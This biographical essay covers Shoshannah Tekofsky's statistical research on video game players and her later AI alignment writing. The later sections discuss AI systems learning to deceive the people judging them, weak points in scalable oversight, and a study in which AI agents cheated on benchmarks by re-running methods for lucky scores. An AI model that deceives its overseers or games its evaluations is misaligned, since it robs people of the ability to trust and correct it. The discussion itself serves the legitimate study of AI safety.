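# Shoshannah Tekofsky: from video game research to writing on AI safety

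## Career outline and doctoral research on video game players

Shoshannah Tekofsky is a researcher and writer who moved from studying video game players to AI safety. She worked as a game tester early on and took a master's in computer science at Utrecht University, where a small project on video games grew into a plan for a doctorate, as she recounted in *Does your World of Warcraft character give away who you are?*, an article on Tilburg University's news site, Univers. She wrote her thesis at Tilburg under Pieter Spronck and Eric Postma, spent some time at the MIT Media Lab, and defended the thesis on 19 June 2017.

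In 2022 she turned to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She began by reading part-time, according to Akash, who interviewed her for the Effective Altruism Forum three months after she started. She published her studies, and a research agenda that draws on her doctoral background, on LessWrong, a public forum where researchers post and discuss much of the field's informal work. She is now on the technical staff of Sage, the nonprofit that runs AI Digest, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. At Sage she works on the AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents share real-world goals. The agents are language models that use tools, such as a computer, to pursue a goal over many steps.

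### Player modelling and the PsyOps data

Player modelling means inferring a player's characteristics, such as age or motivation, from data about how they play. Developers use it to predict who will stop playing or to fit a game's difficulty to the player. In her doctoral thesis, *You are who you play you are* (2017), Tekofsky examined how far people's personality, age and motivation to play relate to their play style, meaning their pattern of behaviour in a game. Earlier work on personality had used groups of 24 and 44 students in a laboratory. She wanted to study thousands of people playing as they normally do, so she needed a game with publicly available player statistics. She chose Battlefield 3, a military-themed team shooter that met this requirement and that she knew well.

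She collected the data set, PsyOps, through a promotional website over six weeks in the summer of 2012, eight months after the game came out. The front page drew about 30,000 unique visits and the questionnaire page 20,000, and 13,367 people submitted their data. They gave their age, country, gaming platform and player name, and rated 100 statements about their personality. The site used the player name to fetch 826 game statistics from a public database, and showed participants their personality profile in return. Tekofsky removed 38 people who gave an age below 12 or above 65. She also removed one player whose statistics lay more than 80 standard deviations from everyone else's. That player turned out to be documenting a public challenge to play the whole game in an odd way. This left 13,328 people with a mean age of just under 25.

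The participants were volunteers, which skewed the sample toward skilled players. Their win-loss ratios, kill-death ratios and scores per minute were well above those of the general player population. Tekofsky suspects that experts converge on whatever works, leaving less room for personal differences, so links between traits and play might be stronger among ordinary players. That is reasonable, but a sample with few beginners cannot test it. The volunteers' average scores on all five personality dimensions were also above the midpoint of the scale. Because the test has no official norms, it is hard to say whether they were unusual people or rated themselves a little too favorably.

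Nobody verified the ages that players reported. The age distribution dips at 17 and jumps at 18, and Battlefield 3 was rated 18+ in most countries, so some 17-year-olds probably added a year. Random errors in age make a correlation look weaker than it is. Errors clustered around age 18 are a bigger problem because they particularly distort comparisons among the youngest players.

### Personality

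The 100 statements measure the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits: openness (a taste for novelty and abstract ideas), conscientiousness (a tendency to be organised and careful), extraversion (outgoingness), agreeableness (concern for other people) and emotional stability (a tendency not to experience negative emotions).

The personality analysis included 5,426 of the 13,328 players. The statistics database changed its format during the collection, so only the first 9,366 submissions were usable. From these, Tekofsky dropped players who had declined to be named in the credits (she took willingness as a sign of seriousness), had overused one answer, or had barely played. She also dropped players with infinite ratios, such as those who had never lost a match. From the 826 raw statistics she built 170 play style variables, such as kills per death or the share of time spent in a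 given role, and correlated each with the five personality traits, for a total of 850 correlations.

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance that two measures have in common. In a large sample, r is significant at the usual 5% level once it exceeds roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of people. For 13,328 people that threshold is about 0.017, so a "significant" correlation could account for about 0.03% of the variance and be useless for telling one person from another. In addition, 850 tests at the 5% level produce about 42 significant results by chance alone. Tekofsky therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and here requires a probability below 0.000059. For 5,426 players, this raises the threshold to an r of about 0.055, or 0.3% of the variance.

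Fifty-eight of the 850 correlations passed the threshold. None exceeded 0.2, which would explain 4% of the variance, and they formed no sensible pattern, such as one trait being consistently associated with good performance. Conscientiousness accounted for 19 of the 58, the most of any trait. When Tekofsky correlated the play style variables with the 100 individual statements, none of the correlations passed.

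The personality chapter of the thesis concludes that the links between personality and play style are too small and too scattered to infer someone's personality from their game statistics, and the evidence supports this. The abstract is wrong to say that personality did not "significantly" relate to play style in a sample of 13,000. The sample was 5,426, and 58 correlations were significant under a strict test, when chance alone would have produced fewer than one.

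Giel van Lankveld and colleagues had earlier reported stronger correlations, of 0.40 to 0.50, between extraversion and play in a role-playing game. Tekofsky offers several reasons for the difference. Her data were totals over a player's whole history, while the laboratory studies recorded moment-to-moment choices, such as what to say in a conversation. Her players were also a varied international group playing at home, and a shooter may offer fewer ways to express personality than a role-playing game does. She concedes that a study by Nick Yee and colleagues is evidence against the last explanation, because it found correlations about as small as hers among 1,040 players of World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game. Sample size also explains part of the gap. With 24 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study of that size can report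 only large effects or none.

Yee's group looked at correlations below 0.2 and concluded that personality does show in play, and Tekofsky at first concluded the same. In *PsyOps*, a two-page summary of their 2013 conference paper, Tekofsky, Spronck and colleagues reported that play style correlates significantly with personality. They used 6,373 players and 173 play style variables, counted 311 correlations as significant at the 0.05 level, and mentioned no correction for the number of tests. Only four of the 311 exceeded 0.1. The data hardly changed between the paper and the thesis, but the threshold changed, as did Tekofsky's view of how large a correlation must be to count as a relationship. Her later reading is the better one for anyone who hopes to replace a personality test with a game, which was the original idea.

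Age may explain even the few patterns in the 2013 summary. Tekofsky and colleagues reported that conscientious players acted more slowly, but also that older players were slower and that age correlated with all five traits, at 0.20 for conscientiousness if the figures follow the usual order. Two measures that both depend on age will correlate with each other by roughly the product of their correlations with age, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Using the thesis's correlation of −0.37 between age and the rate of kills, that product is about −0.07, and most of the reported personality correlations were below 0.1 in size. In the thesis, Tekofsky splits the players by platform and language when testing personality, but never by age.

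### Age

The thesis's strongest result, on age, began as a by-product of the personality study. Tekofsky first correlated age with 60 play style variables, using a single snapshot of each of the roughly 9,300 players left after the age filter. Fifty-four of the correlations were significant after correction. Older players killed less often, hit with fewer of their shots and died more often per kill. They spent more of their time in tanks (correlation 0.22) and less in jets (−0.24). They had also played Battlefield 3 for more hours (0.20), so a lack of practice at the game does not explain their results.

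The largest correlation, −0.42, is between age and the rate at which players earn points for unlocking equipment. Part of it may reflect hours played, because older players had logged more hours and the game has a limited amount of equipment to unlock. Once players have unlocked everything, their average rate can only fall.

Tekofsky also estimated players' ages from their play style. A regression on 46 of the variables accounted for 45.7% of the variance in age. For individual platforms, the figure was 43.1% for PC, 53.9% for Xbox 360 and 51.7% for PlayStation 3. Ages in the full sample had a standard deviation of 8.3 years, so the model's estimates were typically off by about six years. It could tell a teenager from a forty-year-old most of the time, but it was far too imprecise to enforce an age limit.

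The second study followed players over time. Tekofsky retrieved every snapshot in the database from the game's release to about two years later, and obtained at least two for 10,942 players. For each player and each of 59 variables, she fitted a straight line against hours played. The line's intercept estimates the player's starting value, and its slope estimates how fast that value changed with practice. She then averaged the intercepts and slopes for each year of age from 14 to 42, and correlated those averages with age. Of 118 correlations, 61 were significant after correction, many of them above 0.9.

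Those figures look far stronger than the ones from the snapshot because they are based on averages. Averaging over a hundred or more people of the same age cancels out nearly all the differences between those people and leaves the trend. The thesis nevertheless presents the figures as similarly direct evidence of a large effect. The table compares the two kinds of correlation.

| Play style measure | Correlation with age, individual players | Correlation with age, starting levels averaged by age group |
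|---|---|---|
| Kills per unit of time | −0.37 | −0.97 |
| Score per unit of time | −0.27 | −0.94 |
| Hits per shot | −0.24 | −0.87 |
| Deaths per kill | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Share of time as engineer, a slower role | 0.19 | 0.98 |

The right-hand column shows that the average forty-year-old very consistently starts out slower than the average thirty-year-old. The left-hand column applies to guesses about a particular forty-year-old.

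Everyone got faster with practice. Older players gained speed more quickly than younger ones, but only on actions that do not depend on beating an opponent, which were firing shots, throwing grenades and reviving team-mates (slope correlations with age of 0.62, 0.85 and 0.81). Kill rates (−0.51) and overall scoring rates (−0.72) rose faster among younger players. Older players reduced their deaths per kill more quickly, but the starting gap was about ten times the size of the gains, so catching up would take a great deal of play. Tekofsky finds no consistent advantage for either group in how performance improved.

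Twenty-eight of the 61 significant relationships were curved, with a turning point around age 20. Tekofsky suggests that growing experience and declining mental speed have opposing effects. The rising half of each curve is based on a few teenage groups, whose reported ages are the least trustworthy.

She explains the decline itself by saying that attention, memory, spatial skill and the wish to achieve weaken with age, but she did not measure any of these in the players. Her snapshots cover two years, which is long enough to track a person's practice but too short to show much ageing, so comparing twenty-year-olds with forty-year-olds still means comparing different people from different generations. She notes that younger players may have trained on other shooters, which she could not check with her data.

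### Two models of motivation

Tekofsky built two models of player motivation, one based on behaviour and the other on what players report about themselves. The first, the Directed Action Model, starts from the difficulty of inferring motives from behaviour in daily life, where someone who eats a sandwich may be hungry, bored, polite or in the habit of eating at one o'clock. She argues that games are simplified and that people play them to satisfy immediate wants, so some actions have only one plausible reason. For example, players read the background stories in a game's books only out of interest in its world.

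The model classifies actions by whether they are directed towards a goal, other players, the game's fantasy, or any combination of these. Collecting trophies is purely goal-directed, chatting is player-directed, and reading lore is fantasy-directed. Competing against another player is both goal- and player-directed. The three directions and their combinations make seven categories, and an eighth covers undirected actions, which come from failure, experiment or whim. The directions stand for the achievement, social and immersion motives that Yee had already found among players of online role-playing games.

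To profile a player, a researcher would express each action as a rate or a share of the time it was available, label it by category, and collect the same figures from a representative group of players. The researcher would then standardise each figure against that group and average the results within each category. A high share of undirected actions would be a warning, since a player who acts at random will often be placed in a directed category by accident.

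Tekofsky never tested this model, as she acknowledges in the thesis. Its premise is also weaker than the lore example suggests. A player may collect trophies to impress friends, yet this would still count under the model as a pure taste for goals. The share of undirected actions would not reveal this error, because the action has a clear direction but the wrong label.

The second model, GAMR (Game And Mind Research), is a questionnaire and the one she validated. She built it with the MIT Media Lab by merging three published surveys of gaming motivation into 13 factors, including competition, escapism, story, customisation and teamwork, with three statements for each. About 3,000 players of World of Warcraft, the team-based arena game League of Legends and two later Battlefield games filled it in online. The validation used 2,400 of these players, all adults with advanced or native English,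 of whom 2,073 were men.

The main test was a confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers group together as a model predicts. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, the 13-factor version scored 0.90, the five-factor version 0.52 and the single-factor version 0.28. A score of 0.90 is the traditional minimum, but many methodologists now ask for 0.95. Answers to the three customisation statements agreed so closely that the statements were almost one question (a reliability of 0.91), while the teamwork and challenge factors were weak, with reliabilities of about 0.45 and 0.50. Tekofsky proposes rewriting their statements.

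She also checked whether the scores made sense against other facts about the players. Among people who played only one of the games, 12 of the 13 motives differed between at least two groups. Battlefield players scored higher than World of Warcraft players on competition and excitement, and lower on fantasy and story. Age, gender and being a native English speaker together explained at most 7% of the variance in any motive. Personality was more closely related to the motives. Agreeableness correlated at 0.39 with enjoying the company of other players, and emotional stability at −0.37 with escapism. These correlations are far larger than any between personality and logged behaviour in Battlefield 3. However, players reported both their personality and their motives in one sitting, and people who describe themselves as friendly in one set of answers tend to do so in another.

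The validation does not include data on how participants played. When the project began, Tekofsky told Univers that the games' developers would supply data on participants' behaviour to compare with their answers. Nobody had extracted those statistics by the time she finished the thesis, so she knew which games the GAMR players chose but not what they did in them. Her third research question was how motivation relates to play style, but the survey supports an answer only about choice of game. As a next step, she proposes connecting the survey with a behavioural model such as the Directed Action Model.

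## Entry into AI alignment in 2022 and her rules for research

Tekofsky came to alignment through *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and among its most pessimistic writers. The essay lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level ability or better across most tasks, to kill everyone. According to Akash, she began to study the subject after reading it and then wrote a post of her own, *Naive Hypotheses on AI Alignment* (2022). The post proposed a beginner's ideas for solving the alignment problem and appeared on LessWrong on 2 July, less than a month after Yudkowsky's essay. It drew 29 comments and 98 points, and only a handful of the roughly fifty posts from the previous two days scored higher. Points come from readers' votes, so the score shows that the forum welcomed her ideas, whether or not they were right.

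She spent a month that summer in Berkeley, California, a centre of alignment research, and tried to meet as many people as she could. She told Akash that people there worked intensely and took what she called an Indiana Jones or James Bond approach, in which someone had a good idea, gathered the others, and a week later it was happening. She felt at once that she belonged, which she attributed to shared norms for behaviour and reasoning.

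By December she had a grant for alignment research and a plan for six months of study, which she announced in *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies* (2022) without naming the funder. Such grants were common. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports work on AI risk, paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, according to *April 2023*, an account of the fund's spending by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). Many were stipends for a few months of independent study or research, including one of $35,625 for three months.

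### Her first picture of the problem

Tekofsky told Akash that she was trying to define the alignment problem before choosing a part of it to work on. She knew the usual division into outer alignment (whether the goal used in training captures what people want) and inner alignment (whether the trained system actually adopts that goal), but she wanted her own model of the problem.

She described four difficulties in aligning AI. People do not know what goal to give an AI, or how to state it so that the system will not misunderstand it. They also cannot easily tell whether a system has learned the goal or is only pretending, because they train it where it can do no harm and then release it where it can. They do not control when AGI arrives, because if the careful companies stop, less careful ones will build it, followed perhaps by criminals or hostile governments. Finally, they get only one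 attempt, and they cannot find out whether it succeeded until the system has outgrown them.

The first two difficulties are close to outer and inner alignment, so her own frame repeated much of the existing one. She added the race between developers and the single attempt, which were also familiar worries by 2022.

One of her early ideas was that it should be enough to solve alignment for the particular goals people want an AGI to have. Most of what she read seemed to treat alignment as the problem of giving an AI any goal at all. She thought a method that works only for good goals would do, since nobody wants a machine that fills the world with paperclips (a stock example in the field), and that looking for such a method would narrow the search.

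The idea helps with some of her four difficulties more than others. A narrower range of goals could make it easier to say what the AI should do. But deception remains a problem, because a system can pretend to hold one specific goal as easily as any other. What she called the goodharting issue, after Goodhart's law, also remains. When people reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, the system improves the stand-in instead. This problem is worse for the goals people care about most, because human flourishing is harder to measure than a count of paperclips.

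### Whether newcomers should read first

One person she consulted told her to spend one or two years reading the literature and following the field's authorities. After that she might extend someone's framework, and only then start on her own ideas. She told Akash that this was "absolutely backward".

Her main reason was that the field was young. Tekofsky thinks young fields leave many ideas unexplored for ordinary reasons, and that only some of these ideas require a genius, though outsiders tend to assume they all do. Everyone may assume somebody else is working on an obvious idea. The community may have decided that an idea is not clever, so nobody wants to be seen defending it, or the idea may sound ridiculous. A newcomer with little reputation to lose can look into all of these, and in her view anyone who takes up the problem has a duty to explore what they can without worrying about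 status.

She also argued that a community can filter crazy ideas more easily than it can produce more of them, and that one person's bad idea may prompt a good one from someone else. Others were already giving this advice. *Miscellaneous First-Pass Alignment Thoughts*, also by a newcomer, says that many people had recommended writing down naive hypotheses as a good way to develop one's thinking and get feedback.

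Her historical example is less reliable. She recalled from a video series on imaginary numbers that the first person to work them out thought the idea too stupid to publish, and that others found his notes a century or two later. In the usual account, Gerolamo Cardano printed a calculation with the square root of a negative number in 1545, and Rafael Bombelli published rules for such numbers in 1572. Cardano thought the result useless but printed it anyway, which supports her argument better than the story she remembered.

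Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, the essay that drew Tekofsky into AI alignment, also makes a case against eager newcomers. He describes a common pattern in which bright young scientists ignore the warnings of a field's veterans, fail, and become veterans themselves. Most fields can recover from such failures, but he argues that humanity cannot if the first serious one kills everyone before they can learn from it. Tekofsky accepts the premise, since her own list of difficulties includes having only one attempt.

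The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky warns against underestimating the problem when people build and deploy AGI, while a mistaken forum post wastes a few minutes of its readers' time. The main drawback of her approach is duplicated effort, when a newcomer spends months on something that an experienced researcher could have ruled out in an afternoon. Posting early or asking someone can prevent that in much less time than two years of reading.

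But mentors were scarce. SERI MATS (now MATS) paired junior researchers with established ones for eight weeks in a shared office in Berkeley. Bergal and colleagues wrote that junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment work when the program began, and that it generally had many more qualified applicants than places. Most newcomers had to rely on comments from strangers for feedback.

Tekofsky's tolerance for odd ideas had a limit. When Akash brought up how people explain disagreements between leading researchers by their "different intuitions", she called an intuition "your feelings in a lab coat". She thought an intuition could suggest where to look, but the person who had it then had to turn it into a testable hypothesis or support it with reasoning. Otherwise the discussion would end with people agreeing to disagree.

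This is a good rule for settling arguments, though she goes too far in adding that everybody's intuitions are equal. An experienced doctor's hunch about a patient deserves more weight than a stranger's, because the doctor has seen how earlier hunches turned out. Alignment researchers in 2022 had little such feedback on the questions that divided them most, such as how a superhuman system would behave, so her claim is closer to true in alignment than in medicine.

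### Three commitments

The rules she published in December came from a worry about social reward. That summer she had read about audience capture, in which a performer gradually becomes whatever the audience applauds. Her example was Nicholas Perry, who first posted videos of himself playing the violin, which drew little interest. He gained viewers when he ate a meal on camera, and they urged him to eat more. In her telling, he ended up caring about neither the violin nor his health.

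She compares his course to a thought experiment about Gandhi and a murder pill. Gandhi accepts a large sum to take a pill that makes him very slightly more willing to kill, because the change is tiny. He is then a little readier to accept the next pill. Each bargain looks reasonable to him, but his values have shifted since the last one, so he should set limits before the first. The article on Perry similarly advised defining an ideal self in advance and committing to it. Tekofsky did so with three principles for her six months of study.

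Her first rule was transparency. She promised to show unfinished work, unflattering confusions, and opinions that might be controversial. She began by admitting that she had a research grant and did not know whether she was the right person for it, which felt to her like breaking a rule. She argued that nobody knew which qualities make a successful alignment researcher, and that people are too biased about themselves to find out by introspection, but that publishing their work lets others judge. She accepted that this would produce more clutter than publishing only her best ideas.

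Her promise to publish everything can make it harder to drop unpopular work, but it does little to remove the social reward, because LessWrong shows a score beside every post. Her later record is consistent with the promise. Her sequence *Research Journals*, which opens with the principles and ends with *Short Notes on Research Process*, has seven entries with scores from 11 to 53, all far below the 98 points of her first post. She continued the sequence after the third and fourth entries scored 11 and 13. The highest-scoring entry was a review of OpenAI's alignment plan.

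Under her second principle, exploration, she promised to try new research paths and document them as she went. She distrusted accounts written afterwards, because memory is selective and people tidy up the story. A journal kept at the time includes more dead ends and lacks hindsight, but readers who find too little in it can stop reading.

She called the third rule paradigmicity. She would work towards a coherent model of the whole alignment problem, place her own work in it and measure her progress by it. If someone asked why she had spent a month on a method, she should be able to explain how it might matter to solving alignment from start to finish. It was the only one of the three rules she strongly recommended to every new researcher. She argued that a map of the problem keeps people from getting lost in subproblems that are merely enjoyable. It also helps them make the intuitive leaps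 between distant parts of the problem that she suspected a solution would need.

The first reason is stronger, since the second is itself an intuition about how breakthroughs happen. Paradigmicity also conflicts with exploration. Someone trying a new approach often cannot explain in advance how it leads to a solution, so strictly requiring that explanation favours approaches that others have already explored. Getting a complete view of the problem also takes a lot of reading. Her disagreement with her adviser was therefore partly about when to read, since she wanted to read to see where her own ideas fit, while he wanted her to finish reading before she formed any.

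The post received little criticism. One reader objected to a disturbing picture, which Tekofsky agreed to remove. Another, Gunnar Zarncke, found the idea of trying to align oneself interesting and asked what was aligning what with what. His question points to a weakness in precommitment. In December, Tekofsky was binding her later self, who would know more about alignment and might have good reason to change her mind. A six-month limit keeps that risk small.

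### The probability grid

To justify exploration, Tekofsky sorted the possible results of her study by whether a path was useful and whether others already knew it. She then guessed how likely each result was if she aimed for unknown paths and if she aimed for known ones.

| Strategy | Known and useful | Known and useless | Unknown and useful | Unknown and useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for unknown paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
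| Aim for known paths | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Tekofsky estimates that aiming for the unknown gives her a 10% chance of finding a new useful path, ten times the chance she would have otherwise. It also gives her an 80% chance of reaching a dead end. Her greatest worry was reaching a dead end that her peers could have predicted, which would make up a quarter of these cases. She says the figures describe her intuitions about herself more than the world.

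Her figures are enough to compare the two strategies, though she did not do the calculation herself. If a known useful result is worth 1, a known useless one 0, a new useful path *v* and a new dead end *d*, then aiming for unknown paths is worth 0.1 + 0.1*v* + 0.6*d*, and aiming for known ones is worth 0.8 + 0.01*v* + 0.09*d*. Aiming for unknown paths is worth more when *v* is greater than (0.7 − 0.51*d*) / 0.09.

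Tekofsky proposes that the field should value exploring a new dead end as highly as a known useful path, which makes *d* equal to 1. Exploring is then the better choice if a new useful path is worth more than about 2.1 times a known one. If new dead ends are worth nothing, a new useful path must be worth more than about 7.8 times a known one.

She values dead ends generously. A documented dead end saves effort only if someone else would have taken the same path and reads the warning first, and the stranger the path, the fewer such people there are. But she also doubted that the known useful paths were really useful. If they are worth half as much as assumed, the higher threshold halves to about 3.9.

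Even 7.8 is a low threshold if a new path might lead to solving alignment, so the result depends mostly on her one-in-ten chance of finding a new useful path in six months. If that chance were 3%, with the other seven percentage points going to new dead ends, the thresholds would rise from 2.1 and 7.8 to 6 and 35. At 1%, exploring would be no more likely to lead to a new useful path than following known ones, and only the value of its dead ends could justify it.

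The grid also covers a single period of study, so its figures leave out the possibility that someone who spends six months on established methods may be better at finding new ones in the next six. Tekofsky allowed for something like this, writing that people might explore perfectly well after starting with existing methods. If they do, her adviser's plan loses less than the grid suggests, though one or two years would still be a long wait.

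## Her arguments about alignment plans and collective intelligence

In January 2023, after *Three Alignment Schemas & Their Problems*, *Loose Threads on Intelligence* and *Optimizing Human Collective Intelligence to Align AI*, Tekofsky posted *Reflections on Deception & Generality in Scalable Oversight* in her study journal. It reviews OpenAI's alignment plan, written by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Rob Bensinger, on behalf of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, had publicly challenged AI safety researchers to review that plan. Tekofsky hoped that attempting the challenge would test her skill and bring her feedback from people who disagreed with one another.

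### OpenAI's plan and the risk of deception

OpenAI started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. For harder tasks, OpenAI planned to train assistant models that would help people judge answers, for example by splitting a task into smaller pieces, and to train more capable models on those judgements. It would use these methods to build an AI that does alignment research, whose proposals people would judge with their assistants' help. OpenAI planned to work on all three parts in parallel.

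The assistants are a form of scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Anthropic's paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the underlying problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Leike explained the reasoning in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Judging an answer should be easier than producing it, an assistant makes judging easier still, and judging the assistant's help should be easier again.

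Tekofsky praised OpenAI for publishing its reasoning and noted that Leike had already discussed nearly every known objection on his blog. Her main worry was deception. Under the plan, people have to notice and correct bad output at every stage while the system grows more capable. Each correction blocks one behaviour, and a system still pursuing the same result will move to the nearest behaviour nobody has blocked. She argued that this behaviour will eventually be deceiving the people who judge its output. If OpenAI replies that AI assistants will catch the deception, someone has to know that the assistants are still aligned and clever enough to notice it.

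Erik Jenner, who read her draft, suggested a further problem: errors could accumulate as developers build the assistants over many rounds. She credited him in a footnote but left the problem out of her analysis because she had not thought of it herself. Soares offered *Deep Deceptiveness* as a fragment of his own answer to where plans like OpenAI's fail. In *Truth and Advantage* he argued that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the world. Developers can train a system to avoid deceptive thoughts, but a more capable system may find a new way of looking at its situation in which the training no longer applies and deception is still useful.

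Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They used a lie detector while labelling training data and sent suspicious answers to more expensive, trusted reviewers. Undetected deception fell from 34% to 14% as the models grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. But Tekofsky's argument is about systems that are more capable than their judges, and 14% is still a lot for a plan that depends on catching deception at every step.

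### Whether alignment research needs general intelligence

Tekofsky thought it extremely unlikely that a fairly narrow AI could make real progress on alignment, as OpenAI hoped. She defines general intelligence as the ability to perform a wider set of operations on a wider set of inputs. For example, someone who knows how to add can do it with apples they see, boats they hear about or mathematical functions, and if they learn to subtract, they can try that on all of them too. In her view, a new idea comes from bringing in information from another domain and finding a new operation to apply to the original problem. Nobody knows in advance which domain will help with alignment, so the researcher AI would need access to many. An AI that general would be dangerous, and building it safely would require having already solved alignment.

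She also rejected the reply that trying a narrow system first does no harm. She argued that optimism from a leading company makes the risk look smaller and gives competitors a reason to hurry. If the narrow system produces nothing useful, its developers will be tempted to keep making it slightly more general, with no agreed point at which to stop.

Akash, who had interviewed her the year before, doubted that new ideas require generality. He imagined a system that never has an idea beyond human reach but works 10,000 times faster than people, and so finds ideas they would otherwise have found too late. He also imagined one that is superhuman at producing ideas but poor at filtering them. He conceded that people who know more about cognition might find such systems unrealistic. Tekofsky suspected that they meant different things by an idea and asked for his definition. He gave a broad one that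 included new subproblems, proposals, code and ways to set priorities.

A study that Anthropic published in August 2026 makes it possible to test part of this disagreement. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods, and tried each one on a small open model, using a single GPU for about 30 minutes.

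Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They hid a further benchmark from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability. The check for damage could miss a drop of around ten points, and the winning methods did lower measured instruction-following for all ten failures.

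The agents' leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But 30 new runs that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

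This is consistent with Tekofsky's claim that useful alignment research takes a general system, since Claude Opus 4.8 is one. But it counts against her claim that such a system cannot be built safely until alignment is solved, at least for failures a benchmark can measure. The model did useful alignment work under supervision, and the supervision was necessary. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly agents re-running the same method to get a lucky score. None of the 39 was a winning method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

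In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. This resembles OpenAI's earlier proposal to have one AI help align a stronger one.

It is harder to say whether the agents had new ideas. Tekofsky predicted that giving an AI the mathematics of alignment would bring speed without insight, and the agents' success did owe much to speed. They also kept close to the literature, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy followed the same published approach. But keeping close to the literature was partly a habit. When the researchers accepted only methods that a language model judged novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 respectively for the human ideas.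 In open-ended audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

These results fit Akash's idea of a prolific generator whose ideas need filtering well, although the generator was a general model. The benchmarks filtered its ideas. No benchmark can filter ideas for problems such as scalable oversight itself, or finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. For those problems, a person has to recognise a good idea, and Tekofsky doubted that this is as easy as OpenAI assumed.

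### Judging answers and producing them

Tekofsky traced the assumption that judging is easier to computer science, where checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. She doubted that it holds for human preferences. A person can decide how to spend a free evening by waiting quietly for an idea, or by reading a menu until an option seems good enough. She asked which choice they would endorse more. Whoever writes the menu also influences the choice, and an AI that keeps proposing plausible options could gradually shift people's preferences. She suspected that people are also easier to deceive with solutions they did not produce themselves, but said she had not worked this out.

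She cited evidence from priming, in which an earlier stimulus unconsciously affects later responses. She called it thoroughly researched, but several famous priming experiments have failed to replicate. Her argument does not depend on them, since advertising and default options are enough to show that presentation affects choice.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a smartphone, which is much easier to choose than to build. He allows for exceptions, such as some in cryptography. Leike is comparing the effort of choosing with the effort of building, while Tekofsky asks whether the person would stand by the choice, so both can be right. Buyers also discover a bad phone's flaws by using it, whereas the flaws in a bad alignment proposal may not become clear in time.

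One commenter made a stronger objection that does not involve preferences. Several people had independently come up with something like scalable oversight, so the idea was easy to produce, yet researchers still disagreed about whether it would work. The commenter asked whether anyone would be confident in judging the idea if an AI had proposed it.

Tekofsky also worried that some tasks may be too large for a person to hold in mind, and that people may then split them in a way that leaves out a danger visible only in the whole. Trying again would not necessarily help, because the person checking the pieces would not know what was missing. She recommended that OpenAI decide in advance what measured level of deceptive ability would make it abandon an attempt, and define in advance how narrow the researcher AI must stay. This recommendation is the most practical part of the review, since even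 someone who rejects her arguments about intelligence could adopt it.

### A typology of researchers

While writing the review, Tekofsky found herself analysing the people who disagreed as much as their arguments. *A Simple Alignment Typology* (Tekofsky, 2023) sorts views on alignment into five groups, from most to least optimistic. Sceptics do not expect AGI soon. Humanists think people will solve the problem or coordinate around it fairly easily. Empiricists and rationalists both think the problem is hard and AGI is near. Empiricists want to learn by building and testing, and accept some progress in AI capabilities as a necessary risk, while rationalists want to work out as much as possible before any such progress. Fatalists think humanity is doomed and should not try.

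The post received 34 points and two comments, one from Dan H and one from Tekofsky. Dan H objected to her definition of empiricists. He listed four kinds of experimental work that reduce risk without making AI much more capable: finding hidden triggers for bad behaviour, detecting anomalies, discouraging models from seeking power, and making them honest. Tekofsky asked whether anyone in those areas believed such work could solve the whole alignment problem. Her question is fair, but his objection still holds, because she treats a preference for experiments and a tolerance for risk as one trait, and a researcher can easily prefer experiments without tolerating risk.

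A commenter on the review also questioned her label for the other camp, pointing out that philosophical rationalism, which trusts reason over observation, has little to do with the rationalism of LessWrong, which often sides with the empiricists. She admitted that she had been confused and had first wanted to write "theorists", the word she used in the typology's table. She thought the typology helped her anticipate people's arguments but could not rule out that it would encourage stereotypes.

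### *United We Align*

Tekofsky had said that feedback on the review would help her decide whether to continue with collective intelligence, and she went on to set out a research agenda in *United We Align* (2023). The agenda covers collective human intelligence (CHI), her term for the problem-solving ability of people working together. She treats a group as a network whose intelligence depends on the quantity of its members, their quality (all their individual traits) and their coordination (how they communicate). Improving these could speed up alignment research. She also hoped that studying why people instinctively help one another might inspire a design for aligned AI, much as the brain inspired neural networks.

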